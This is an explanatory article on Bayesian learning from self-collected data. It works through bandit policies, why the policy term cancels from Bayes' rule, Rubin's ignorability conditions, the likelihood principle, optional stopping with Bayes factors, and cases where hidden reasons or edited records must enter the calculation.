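# Bayesian Learning from Data the Learner Chose to Collect

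## What changes when a learner's choices decide what it observes?

A Bayesian learner, which may be a person, a company or a computer program, starts with a set of possible explanations and a probability for each, and updates those probabilities as results come in. Textbooks usually teach this method with data the learner did not choose, such as a fixed number of coin tosses or a file of old measurements. But many learners use self-collected data, meaning observations whose source they chose based on earlier observations. For example, a doctor who prescribes whichever drug has worked best so far learns mostly about that drug, and a news site that shows the headline it expects readers to click learns little about the headlines it did not show.

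### Bayes' rule and the independent sample

*Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014) introduces the method with a drawer of five coins. Two are fair, two land heads 60% of the time, and one lands heads 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it without showing which type it is, and it lands heads.

The three types of coin are the hypotheses. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the toss: 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, from the contents of the drawer. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result under a given hypothesis, so for heads it is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis once the result is in, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

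P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.20, 0.24 and 0.18. Their sum, 0.62, is the overall probability of heads, and dividing each product by it gives posteriors of about 0.32, 0.39 and 0.29. If the same coin lands heads again, these posteriors become the new priors and the same arithmetic gives 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, so the 90% coin, which was the least likely type at the start, is now the most likely.

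Tosses of one coin form an independent sample if the number of tosses is fixed beforehand. The observations all come from one fixed distribution, and none affects which others the learner takes. Statisticians call such observations "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Whichever coin is tossed, the first result has no effect on the second. For an onlooker who does not know which coin it is, a first head still raises the probability of a second from 0.62 to about 0.65, but only because it is evidence about which coin is being tossed.

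### From belief to action and back

A learner that chooses what to toss uses its beliefs to pick an action, updates those beliefs on the result, and uses the updated beliefs to pick the next action. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes online recommendation systems that work this way, using past data to make today's recommendations and users' responses as data for tomorrow's. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) reserves the term "passive learning" for the ordinary case, in which the learner is given the data and only has to generalise from them. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (Du, Nair and Janson, 2025) lists clinical trials, mobile health, online education and robotics among the fields where earlier results influence which data are collected next.

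The standard small model of the loop is the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler repeatedly chooses among several machines whose average payoffs are different and unknown. Each option is called an arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out the two assumptions that matter here. Each arm has its own fixed payoff distribution, and every play of that arm is an independent draw from it. The learner sees only the result of the arm it played.

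The second assumption is the main reason a learner's choices affect its data, as one of Slivkins's examples shows. An investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning can see in the evening how every other stock did. The investor's choices determine the profit but have no influence on the data, which would be the same for somebody who never invested. A shop that tries out prices learns something about the prices it didn't offer. A sale at one price implies that the customer would also have paid any lower price, but doesn't show whether they would have paid a higher one. The news site's data depend entirely on its choices, because it never learns whether a reader would have clicked a headline it did not show.

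In reinforcement learning more generally, an action can also change the situation the learner faces next, as a move in chess does. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the bandit as the special case with only one situation. Playing an arm yields a payoff and some information but leaves every machine unchanged.

### Policies

A learner's history is the record of all its actions and their results so far. Its policy is the rule that uses the history to choose the next action, possibly with some randomness. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, write a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each arm, which may depend on the entire history. Any randomness in the choice comes from a source independent of the payoffs.

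Three kinds of policy are common, and an example from Russo and colleagues shows how they differ. Arms 1 and 2 have each been tried a thousand times, with 600 and 400 successes respectively. Arm 3 has been tried only five times, with two successes.

The greedy policy always takes the action that looks best now and ignores what the learner could find out. Here it plays arm 1. One more result barely changes an average over a thousand trials, so the greedy learner will probably keep playing arm 1 and leave arm 3 at five trials, which are too few to give a reliable estimate of how good arm 3 is.

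Under an upper-confidence-bound rule, the learner plays the arm with the highest plausible value. In the version that Slivkins presents, each arm's score is its average so far plus an allowance of √(2 ln T / n), where T is the planned number of rounds and n is the number of times the learner has tried that arm. The allowance shrinks as trials accumulate. If the plan is for 3,000 rounds, the three scores are about 0.73, 0.53 and 2.19, so arm 3 gets the next trial. A score can exceed 1, even though a chance of success cannot, because it is only used to rank the arms. If arm 3 went on succeeding 40% of the time, it would keep the top score until it had been tried about 150 times, and then the learner would go back to arm 1.

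Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. A hypothesis here is a set of success chances, one for each arm. If the learner initially treated every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, Thompson sampling plays arm 1 with probability about 0.82, arm 3 with probability about 0.18, and arm 2 almost never. Russo and colleagues point out that these are the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best.

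So three learners with identical records, and even identical beliefs, can choose different arms on the next round. From then on, their records differ too.

### Independent results, dependent data

When a learner chooses which data to collect, each result is an independent draw from the arm that produced it, but the data set as a whole is not an independent sample. These two claims sound contradictory, and people often mistake one for the other.

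Given the true success chances and the arm the learner has just chosen, earlier results carry no further information about what that arm will produce next. Across the whole record, however, earlier results helped determine which arm supplied the later ones and how many results each arm ended up with. Du and colleagues describe the resulting data as "not i.i.d., Markovian, or even stationary". That is, the draws do not come independently from one distribution, they need not depend on the past only through the latest observation, and the probabilities that govern them can shift during the run.

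The two claims are easier to understand together if we imagine that, before the experiment begins, someone fills in a long hidden list for each arm, drawing every entry independently from that arm's distribution. The first time the learner plays an arm, it reads the first entry on that arm's list, the second time it reads the second, and so on. Shin and colleagues set this up as a table with one column per arm, and note that it is statistically indistinguishable from an experiment that generates each result on the spot. Slivkins calls each list a "reward tape". Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo write of "stacks of samples" in *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020).

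The average of the first ten entries on a list behaves exactly like an average of ten independent results, whatever the policy. The policy determines only how far down each list the learner reads. But that choice depends on the entries already read, so the average of all the entries the learner read from a list differs from an average over a fixed number of entries, because the number of entries in it depends on their values.

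Slivkins gives a small example of what can go wrong. A learner plays an arm in rounds 1 and 2, plays it in round 3 only if both results were failures, and never plays it again. Suppose each play succeeds independently with probability 1/2. In the runs where the arm ends with three trials, the first two results were always failures. In the runs where it ends with two, the results were failure–success, success–failure or success–success, all equally likely. Among those runs, a failure on the first play guarantees a success on the second, while a success on the first leaves the second at even odds. Sorting the runs by how many trials the arm received creates this dependence, and an analyst does the same sorting by taking the final number of trials as given.

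The effect can occur even with one arm, because deciding when to stop is also a choice about what to observe. If a learner reads down a single list until it reaches a success, the last entry it reads will always be a success. Companies routinely use stopping rules that depend on the data. *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments* (Adusumilli, Gu and Tao, 2026) studies 78 online experiments that the fashion retailer ASOS ran between 2019 and 2020. ASOS ended each experiment using a rule that depended on the results, and has not published the rule.

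### Three trials and two arms

The smallest example with a real choice between arms comes from Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. Arm 1 succeeds with chance m1 and arm 2 with chance m2. The learner tries each arm once. It then makes a third and last trial on the arm that did better, and goes to arm 1 if the two are tied. This is the greedy policy, cut down to a single decision. The first two results can fall out in four ways:

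| Arm 1, first trial | Arm 2, first trial | Probability | If m1 = m2 = 0.5 | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | (1 − m1)(1 − m2) | 1/4 | Arm 1 |
| Failure | Success | (1 − m1)m2 | 1/4 | Arm 2 |
| Success | Failure | m1(1 − m2) | 1/4 | Arm 1 |
| Success | Success | m1m2 | 1/4 | Arm 1 |

When both arms have a 0.5 chance of success, arm 1 gets only one trial in a quarter of runs. That trial is always a failure, because a success on arm 1's first trial always leads to a second. In the other three quarters of runs, arm 1 gets two trials, and the first is a success in two thirds of those runs. Arm 2 gets a second trial only when its first trial succeeded and arm 1's failed, so whenever arm 2 has two results, the first is a success.

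The hidden lists have none of this lopsidedness. The first and second entries on arm 1's list are each a success in half of all runs, including the runs where the learner never reads the second. When both chances are 0.5, the three results in order of arrival are three independent tosses of a fair coin, and the distortion appears only when someone sorts them by arm.

When the arms have unequal chances of success, the results in order of arrival may not be independent. Suppose arm 1 succeeds with chance m1 = 0.8 and arm 2 with chance m2 = 0.2. The third observation is a success with chance 0.2 if arm 1 failed and arm 2 succeeded, and with chance 0.8 otherwise. Its distribution therefore depends on the first two observations, which the definition of an independent sample rules out.

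Nie and colleagues attribute the pattern to the different effects of good and bad early luck. An arm that starts luckily gets more trials, which tend to bring its average back towards the truth, while an arm that starts unluckily gets fewer, so its low average is less likely to be corrected. Averaged over many runs, each arm's sample mean is therefore too low.

Suppose a learner ends one such run with a single failure recorded for arm 1. It can apply Bayes' rule to that failure as if the data were an independent sample, since, as Adusumilli and colleagues note, the formula is the same either way. But is the resulting posterior still right, given that arm 1 would have had a second trial if the first had succeeded? Are the learner's estimates and margins of error still accurate over many runs with the same two arms? If it continues past the third trial, will it ever return to arm 1, or can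 it stop learning while favouring the wrong arm? And what will it come to believe if its model is wrong from the start, for example because the arms' chances of success drift while all its hypotheses assume they are fixed?

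## Does Bayes' rule need a correction for self-collected data?

Bayes' rule needs no correction, provided the learner chose its actions using only what it recorded. A learner that has seen one failure on arm 1 and two successes on arm 2 should hold the same beliefs whether it chose the third trial greedily, chose it by coin toss or fixed the whole sequence in advance. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and nobody seriously disputes it. Statisticians still argue about how useful the resulting posterior is to someone who only partly believes the prior.

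### Why the policy cancels

Write H for a hypothesis, a₁, a₂ and so on for the learner's actions, and y₁, y₂ and so on for their results. The probability of a whole history under H is a product with two terms per round, one for the action and one for its result:

P(history | H) = P(a₁ | H) × P(y₁ | a₁, H) × P(a₂ | a₁, y₁, H) × P(y₂ | a₁, y₁, a₂, H) × …

This much holds for any process. Now suppose the learner follows a policy, so that each action depends on the earlier history and perhaps on a coin toss that has nothing to do with H. Once the earlier history is given, H makes no difference to the action, and it drops out of every action term:

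P(a₂ | a₁, y₁, H) = P(a₂ | a₁, y₁)

Multiply all the action terms together and call the product C. Multiply all the result terms together and call that product L(H). Then P(history | H) = C × L(H), and C is the same number for every hypothesis. Bayes' rule becomes

P(H | history) = P(H) × C × L(H) / Σ P(H′) × C × L(H′) = P(H) × L(H) / Σ P(H′) × L(H′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis H′. C cannot be zero, because the history did happen, so it cancels. The remaining formula is the one for a learner that fixed its actions beforehand.

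For a numerical check, suppose each arm is either good, with a 0.8 chance of success, or poor, with a 0.2 chance, and the learner starts with independent even odds on each arm. It sees a failure on arm 1, then two successes on arm 2. Given those results, a greedy learner that starts by trying each arm once would certainly take those three actions, so C = 1. A learner that tosses a fair coin to choose the arm for the third trial has C = 1/2.

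| Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Prior | L(H) | Prior × C × L(H), greedy | Prior × C × L(H), coin toss | Posterior for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.25 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.188 |
| Good | Poor | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Poor | Good | 0.25 | 0.512 | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0.753 |
| Poor | Poor | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.047 |

Under Thompson sampling, with a coin toss to settle ties, C would be 0.26, and the last column would still be the same.

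After a failure on arm 1 and a success on arm 2, the greedy policy chooses arm 2 under all four hypotheses, so that choice adds no evidence beyond the two results that caused it. Arm 1 would have had a second trial if its first had succeeded, but the learner already knows that the first trial failed.

Du and colleagues use the same cancellation for any rule that chooses the next measurement based on the history, and include the policy terms in the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin (2026) rely on the cancellation too in *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits*, where they design sensors that choose each setting, such as the direction of a radar beam, based on the current posterior. Their update formula contains the probability of the reading given the setting and the unknown state, but no term for how the sensor chose that setting.

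### Ignorable choice

Bayes' rule needs no correction when the learner's choices are ignorable, meaning that each action depends only on the recorded history and on randomness unrelated to the unknown hypothesis. Choices made for unrecorded reasons, such as a doctor's unwritten impression of a patient, can violate this condition.

The idea goes back to *Inference and missing data*, in which Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that determines which data are missing. In a bandit problem, the missing data are the entries on each arm's hidden list that the learner never reads, and the process is the learner's policy.

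Rubin gave two conditions for Bayesian inference. First, the data must be "missing at random", meaning here that, given the values the learner saw, the probability of this particular pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. Second, any unknown parameter of the process that causes the gaps must be "distinct" from the unknown of interest, so that knowing how the learner chooses would provide no information about the arms' rewards. A policy that chooses using only the record meets both conditions.

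Rubin set a further condition for inferences about a sampling distribution, which describes how an estimate would vary over repeated runs with the same truth. The data must also be "observed at random", meaning that which values are missing must not depend on the observed values either. A greedy policy breaks this condition because it abandons an arm in response to recorded failures. Bayes' rule can therefore be safe to use on a data set even when an ordinary average is not.

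In *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, Kristensen and Parner (2025) prove that the likelihood for a clinical trial with a "well-behaved" design is proportional to the likelihood under a fixed design. A design is well-behaved if each design choice is independent of the treatment effect given the history, and each result is independent of the earlier history given the current choice and the effect. The first condition alone is enough for the policy terms to cancel. In a game like chess, the second condition fails because earlier moves affect later results. The policy terms still cancel, but the result terms have to describe that dependence correctly.

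### The likelihood principle

In the final formula, the data appear only in L(H). Many statisticians have wanted to make this a rule for everyone, Bayesian or not. Under this rule, called the likelihood principle, two sets of results are equal evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihoods are proportional.

The standard example, in Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The likelihood principle*, has two experimenters who each toss a coin and record nine heads and three tails. One had planned to toss it twelve times, and the other had planned to stop at the third tail. If θ is the coin's chance of heads, the two results have these probabilities:

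- Twelve tosses: 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³
- Stop at the third tail: 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

The numbers 220 and 55 count the orders in which the tosses could have come out under each plan. Neither depends on θ, so they cancel from Bayes' rule just as C does. A conventional significance test gives different results for the two experiments because it adds up the probabilities of this result and every more extreme possible result, and the two plans allow different extreme results. Testing for a bias towards heads, the first experimenter gets a p-value of about 0.07 and the second about 0.03, which fall on opposite sides of the customary 0.05 threshold.

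Bayes' rule implies the likelihood principle as long as the prior does not depend on the experiment. Non-Bayesians need a separate argument for the principle, and Allan Birnbaum gave one in 1962. His first premise is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one that is run matters. His second is that two outcomes of a single experiment are equal evidence if they agree on a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps all the information about the unknown. Birnbaum used a coin toss to combine two experiments into one. In the combined experiment, outcomes with proportional likelihoods share a sufficient statistic, so they are equal evidence there. By the first premise, they remain equal evidence when each experiment is run alone. People have been suspicious of the argument ever since, because its premises sound mild but its conclusion rules out most significance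 testing. Berger and Wolpert, who defend the principle, report that Birnbaum ultimately came close to rejecting it.

### The same record and different runs

Adaptive choice does not change the posterior for a given record, though people still often say it does. Over many runs with the same two arms, however, a different policy produces different records, and therefore a different distribution of posteriors.

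Suppose both arms are in fact good. A learner that follows the fixed plan of arm 1, arm 2, arm 1 ends up believing that arm 1 is good with probability 0.94 in 64% of runs, 0.50 in 32% and 0.06 in 4%. The greedy learner also ends at 0.94 in 64% of runs, but it ends at 0.50 in only 19%, at 0.06 in fewer than 1%, and at 0.20 in the remaining 16%. It ends at 0.20, which the fixed plan never produces, when arm 1 fails once and the learner doesn't try it again.

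An arm's posterior can also stay wide because the learner rarely tried it. In Russo and colleagues' three-arm example, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.015 for the leading arm, which has a thousand trials, and 0.17 for the arm with only five. Two successes in five trials planned in advance would give exactly the same spread, so the width does not come from an error in the updating.

Arms that are independent under the prior also remain independent under the posterior, even when the learner chooses which arm to try. Independence means that the prior is a product of one factor per arm. Each result term in L(H) involves only the arm that produced the result, so L(H) is also such a product, and so is the posterior. In the table, the probability that arm 1 is poor and arm 2 is good is 0.753, the product of the separate probabilities 0.8 and 0.941. Across runs, the data from the two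 arms are dependent, because arm 1's results affect how often the learner tries arm 2. But within one run, given the history, learning more about arm 2 gives no reason to revise a belief about arm 1.

This depends on the prior. If the learner had known from the start that exactly one arm was good, only the two middle rows of the table would be possible. The successes on arm 2 would then be evidence against arm 1, and the probability that arm 1 is good would be about 0.015 instead of 0.2.

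### Calibration under the prior

A learner that trusts its own model and prior cannot expect its beliefs to drift in a known direction, whatever it does next. Let h be the history so far. The learner will take some action a and see some result y, and its expected new belief in H is the sum, over all such pairs, of the probability of the pair times the belief the pair would lead to:

Σ P(a, y | h) × P(H | h, a, y) = Σ P(H, a, y | h) = P(H | h)

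The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second adds up all the ways H can be true. The policy affects each pair's probability, but the total equals today's belief in H under every policy.

After a failure on arm 1 and a success on arm 2, for instance, the learner gives arm 2 a 0.8 probability of being good. If it tries arm 2 again, it expects a success with probability 0.68, which would raise that figure to 0.94, and a failure with probability 0.32, which would lower it to 0.50. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8. If it tries arm 1 instead, its belief about arm 2 stays at 0.8, so the average is the same however the learner chooses between the arms.

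The posterior is therefore calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often hypotheses are true across the cases the prior describes. Kristensen and Parner explain this with an imaginary collection of many trials. For each trial, the unknowns are drawn from the prior and the trial is run with those values. Among the trials that produced one particular set of data, the share in which H is true is the posterior probability of H. In the two-arm example, if we repeatedly drew both arms at random and ran the greedy learner on them, arm 1 would be good in one fifth of the runs with a single failure recorded for it, which equals the learner's posterior probability of 0.20.

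But this guarantee is about an average over the prior. If we fix both arms as good, the learner still finishes at 0.20 in 16% of runs, although arm 1 is good in every run. The figure of 0.20 was right because of the runs with a poor arm 1, which no longer occur. For the same reason, calibration does not determine how often an interval would contain one fixed true value.

### Stopping when the data look good

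The longest-running dispute on this question is about the decision to stop collecting data, and the same cancellation applies to it. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) point out in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* that if the stopping rule depends only on the data, then given the data, the probability of stopping is 1 under every hypothesis, so stopping is not evidence for any hypothesis over another.

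Many statisticians have found this outrageous. Leonard Savage, who became one of the idea's best-known champions, recalled thinking it "patently wrong" when he first heard it in 1952. Ten years later he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted an idea "so patently right".

The case against using Bayes' rule uncorrected starts with an experimenter who takes readings from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and true mean 0, and stops as soon as the average of the n readings so far is more than 2/√n away from zero. With probability 1 the experimenter eventually stops, though it may take an enormous number of readings. The usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96/√n, then excludes the true mean in every run. A Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats all real values alike, would ignore the stopping rule and report the same interval. In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish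 and Teddy Seidenfeld gave this danger its usual name, "reasoning to a foregone conclusion." *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) describes the frequentist remedy, which is to report the probability of finding a nominally significant result at some stopping point. That probability grows with every look at the data.

Berger and Wolpert reply that this makes evidence depend on plans nobody carried out. They imagine a scientist with 100 readings and an average of 0.2, two standard errors from zero. This result is significant at the 0.05 level if the scientist had meant to stop there. If the scientist would have taken another 100 readings after a disappointing result, the threshold rises to 2.18 standard errors, and the same 100 readings are no longer significant.

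They also have an argument that holds by frequentist standards. Suppose a coin toss decides between two plans: toss a second coin once, or toss it once and repeat only after a tail. Either plan can end after one toss, with a head. An analyst who thinks the plan matters might then estimate the chance of heads as 1 under the first plan and 0.8 under the second. Reporting 0.9 in both cases gives a smaller average squared error, whatever the true chance is. This is a good argument against adjusting estimates for the stopping rule, though it doesn't help someone who worries about how often they will be fooled.

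A theorem addresses that worry. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under a rival. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the alternative is that it has a 0.8 chance of heads. Each head multiplies the Bayes factor against the null by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1. The Bayes factor starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 however long the tossing continues.

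An experimenter might plan to stop the first time the factor reaches k, or at a very distant deadline if it never does. The factor's expected value on stopping is still 1. It is never negative, and it is at least k in every run that reaches the target, so k times the probability of reaching the target is at most 1. This holds however distant the deadline is, so the probability of ever reaching k is at most 1/k. Someone trying to get odds of 20 to 1 against a true null will therefore fail at least 95% of the time, even with no deadline. The bound still holds when the experimenter chooses among arms, provided the null specifies the outcome probabilities for every arm, because the average multiplier is then 1 for each arm.

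The foregone conclusion in the example is possible only because the prior is flat. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that a Bayesian with an ordinary prior cannot design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a hypothesis. The expected posterior probability equals the prior probability, so if some results raise the probability, others must lower it. This argument doesn't apply to a flat prior over an endless line, because such a prior is "improper", meaning that its total is infinite and cannot be scaled to 1, so there is no average over it to take.

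An ordinary prior that puts positive probability on a mean of exactly zero gives quite different results. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the mean is exactly 0, and under the alternative the mean has a standard normal prior. An average three standard errors from zero gives a Bayes factor of about 18 against the null after 10 readings, but only about 0.9 after 10,000. An experimenter who needs 10,000 readings to reach such an average therefore ends up with slight evidence for the null.

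### Calibrated for whom?

The modern round of the dispute began among psychologists. In 2014 Jeffrey Rouder argued that critics of Bayesian optional stopping were judging Bayesian statistics as if they were frequentist ones. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), De Heide and Grünwald repeated and extended Rouder's simulations, running 20,000 experiments under each of the two hypotheses just described. In one version, each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 readings. Among the experiments that ended at odds of 3.5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis had produced about 3.5 times as many as its rival, as those odds implied.

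This had to happen because, as Hendriksen and colleagues note, every data set with a Bayes factor of c is c times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The same is therefore true of any collection of such data sets, whatever rule determined which ones could occur.

De Heide and Grünwald accept the result but question its relevance. Rouder's simulation draws the true effect from the prior, but researchers often choose priors for convenience. One popular default for the size of an effect is the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. In one of their examples, this prior, taken literally, gives a new fertiliser a more than one-in-twenty chance of adding six metres to the average height of corn. They also asked several Bayesians who use another default prior, for the bias of a coin, to accept a bet that was favourable under that prior, and most refused.

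So they held the effect fixed instead. In a simulated wheat trial, plants averaged 1 metre under the null and 1.3 metres under the alternative, and the analysis used the default Cauchy prior. With 10 readings per experiment, the stated odds were somewhat inaccurate. When experiments stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 readings, the stated odds were badly inaccurate, and experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence. Other values of the effect gave similar results.

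Both sides are right about the mathematics, but the objection is stronger in practice than Rouder allowed. The stopping rule does not change the formula, but it makes the answer more sensitive to a poorly chosen prior. Someone who would bet on the prior can ignore this sensitivity. Judging by de Heide and Grünwald's informal poll, most users of default priors would not bet on them, so these users are less protected than the slogan "no problem for Bayesians" suggests.

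The 1/k bound applies in full only to a simple null hypothesis, one that fixes the probability of every result. A composite null allows several possibilities, and the bound then holds only on average over the prior within the null. Suppose the null is that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5, with weight 0.95, or 0.8, with weight 0.05, and the alternative is 0.9. Five heads in a row give a Bayes factor of about 13 against the null. If the true chance is 0.8, the null is true, yet five straight heads occur 33% of the time, while the bound would allow a factor of 10 or more at most 10% of the time.

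Improper priors cause trouble on a parameter that appears only in the alternative. Multiplying such a prior by any constant leaves it equally valid but changes the Bayes factor, so a threshold of k means nothing. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that improper priors can work for certain parameters that both hypotheses share, such as the unknown spread of the readings in a t-test. With the right improper prior on the spread, the bound holds for every true value of the spread, provided the stopping rule does not depend on the units of measurement.

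Finally, the cancellation fails when the prior depends on the design of the experiment. Harold Jeffreys's recommended prior for a coin differs depending on whether the number of tosses is fixed or tossing stops at a set number of tails. For nine heads and three tails, the posterior average for the chance of heads is 0.73 with the first prior and 0.76 with the second. In regression, a popular default prior depends on the experimental settings used. De Heide and Grünwald describe a researcher who plans for 40 pots of wheat but looks at the results after 23, which leaves it unclear which design should supply the prior. A learner that chooses its design as it goes always has this problem, so it has to fix its prior before the first action and not change it afterward.

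## When do the learner's actions, or the reasons behind them, have to enter the calculation?

The learner's actions have to enter the calculation when they were influenced by something that is relevant to the question but missing from the record, such as a doctor's unwritten impression of a patient or results that somebody deleted. Leaving the actions out in these cases is a mistake. A learner makes the opposite mistake when it counts its own action as evidence although the action was only a guess. Both mistakes come from assigning the wrong probability to the whole record, including the actions, under each hypothesis.

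### Reasons nobody wrote down

Suppose a new drug is either useless or helpful, with even odds. Half of all patients have a mild form of the disease and half a severe form, and their chances of recovery are as follows:

| | No drug | Drug, if useless | Drug, if helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Severe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The doctor gives the drug to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. The log records who got the drug and who recovered, but not how ill anyone was. Of 20 treated patients, 11 recovered.

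An analyst who assumes that the treated patients were typical will expect 55% of them to recover if the drug is useless and 70% if it is helpful. The observed rate is 55%. Bayes' rule then lowers the analyst's probability that the drug helps from 0.50 to 0.27.

But nine in ten of the treated patients were severe cases, so the expected recovery rate is 35% with a useless drug and 54% with a helpful one. At these rates, the same 11 recoveries raise the drug's probability of being helpful to 0.84. More data would make the first analyst's error worse. If 108 of 200 treated patients recovered, the number expected with a helpful drug, that analyst would put the odds at more than 70,000 to 1 against the drug being helpful.

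The doctor treats half of all patients whether or not the drug works, so the bare fact of treatment says nothing about the drug. The doctor's policy matters because it determines which patients the results come from. Writing s for severity, the probability of treating a patient and seeing result y is

P(a, y | H) = Σ P(s) × P(a | s) × P(y | a, s, H)

where the sum runs over mild and severe. The policy term P(a | s) is inside the sum, so it can't be pulled out and cancelled. If the log included severity there would be no sum, and the policy would cancel as before. Suppose it showed that 18 of the 20 were severe, that nine of those recovered, and that both mild patients did. The posterior would then be 0.86, and the analyst could compute it without knowing anything about the doctor's habits.

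An analyst who knows neither the patients' severities nor the doctor's policy can still learn something about how the doctor chose whom to treat. The evidence comes from the untreated patients, even though their results don't directly measure the drug's effect. About 75% of them recover, compared with the 55% expected from an even mix of mild and severe cases. The untreated patients must therefore be mostly mild cases, which means the treated patients are mostly severe ones.

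Sometimes the hidden reason concerns the hypothesis itself. If the doctor had read an unpublished trial and prescribed the drug four times as often when the trial showed it worked as when it didn't, each prescription would be evidence that the drug works, even before anyone saw the patient's result.

### Lost and edited records

In a variant of the earlier example of the three-trial greedy learner, each arm is again equally likely to be good (a 0.8 chance of success) or poor (0.2), but the first two results are lost. The log shows only the third trial, a success on arm 2.

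Taken alone, that success gives a 0.80 probability that arm 2 is good and leaves arm 1 at 0.50. But the greedy learner chooses arm 2 for the third trial only after a failure on arm 1 and a success on arm 2, so anyone who knows the policy can infer the two lost results. The correct probabilities are therefore the same as with the full record, 0.94 for arm 2 and 0.20 for arm 1. If the third trial had been on arm 1, the policy would only narrow down the lost results, because the learner chooses arm 1 after a tie as well as after a success on arm 1 and a failure on arm 2. That choice alone, before counting the third trial's outcome, would put arm 1 at 0.60 and arm 2 at 0.40.

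If the learner had chosen the third arm by coin toss, the choice would reveal nothing, and 0.80 and 0.50 would be right. So two learners with the same surviving log can need different posteriors, which never happens when the log is complete.

Editing data can do more damage than losing it. Kristensen and Parner describe a researcher who completes a study, finds the point at which the running average was highest, and discards everything after it. In a study of one arm with two trials, a researcher who keeps the longer record when there is a tie reports success–success, failure–success and failure–failure in full, but shortens success–failure to a single success. A reader who treats that single success as an unedited record gives the arm a 0.80 probability of being good. The correct probability is 0.50, because a single reported success always means that the second trial failed, and success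 followed by failure has probability 0.16 for both a good arm and a poor one.

A researcher who really stopped at the first success would report the same single success, and 0.80 would be correct, because the decision to stop depended only on a result that is in the record. The edit depended on a result that is missing from the record.

### Picking a winner from related options

Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that the usual Bayesian calculation makes no adjustment when someone picked out a treatment because it did well, though the need for more caution may seem obvious. Kristensen and Parner report that later work by Stephen Senn, and by Micha Mandel and Yosef Rinott, agreed that the cause is a prior that treats the candidates as unrelated.

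Suppose a company tries ten treatments on one patient each and advertises one of those that succeeded, chosen at random. Each treatment is good or poor, with the same success chances as the arms above. If the ten are independent under the prior, the advertised treatment is good with probability 0.80, just as if the company had tested only that one. The other nine results affected its chance of being advertised but give no information about whether it is good.

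Now suppose that the field as a whole is either promising, so that 90% of such treatments are good, or barren, so that only 10% are. With even odds on these two possibilities, a single treatment still starts at 0.50, but the ten are related. The right probability for the advertised treatment then depends on what the reader knows:

| What the reader knows | Probability that the treatment is good |
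|---|---|
| It was the only one tested, and it succeeded | 0.80 |
| The company picked it from the successes among ten | 0.65 |
| The company tested ten, and the other nine failed | 0.31 |

The second figure is lower than the first because even a barren field yields at least one success in ten about 95% of the time, so having a success to advertise is weak evidence that the field is promising. In the last row all ten results are on record, so the company's choice of which to advertise adds no information. David Harville proposed in 2022 that the posterior should account for selection explicitly, and showed how to express this as a change of prior.

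### Can a stopping rule be evidence?

Kristensen and Parner apply the same idea to the design of a trial. Investigator A always collects ten readings. Investigator B stops after five if their average exceeds 1. In a simulated trial with a true effect of 2, the first five readings averaged 0.77, so B continued, and all ten averaged 0.88. With the same prior for the effect (mean 1, standard deviation 2), both investigators get the same posterior mean, 0.89. This is the standard result, and it agrees with the cancellation.

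The paper then treats the threshold as another unknown, and assumes that investigators tend to set it about 0.5 below the true effect, give or take 0.1. On the same data, B's posterior mean rises to 1.62 while A's stays at 0.89. B's rises because B continued, so the threshold must have been above 0.77 and the effect was probably above about 1.27. If the threshold is unrelated to the effect, or only very loosely related, the correction disappears.

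This calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that looking at the data halfway changes a Bayesian's answer. The figure of 1.62 is for someone who knows that the trial continued but not what threshold it used. B's threshold was 1, which suggests an effect of about 1.5 under the paper's prior. Combining that with the ten readings gives a posterior mean of 1.48. A, who never used the threshold, would have to make the same adjustment on learning it. Once the threshold is known, the decision to continue adds no further information.

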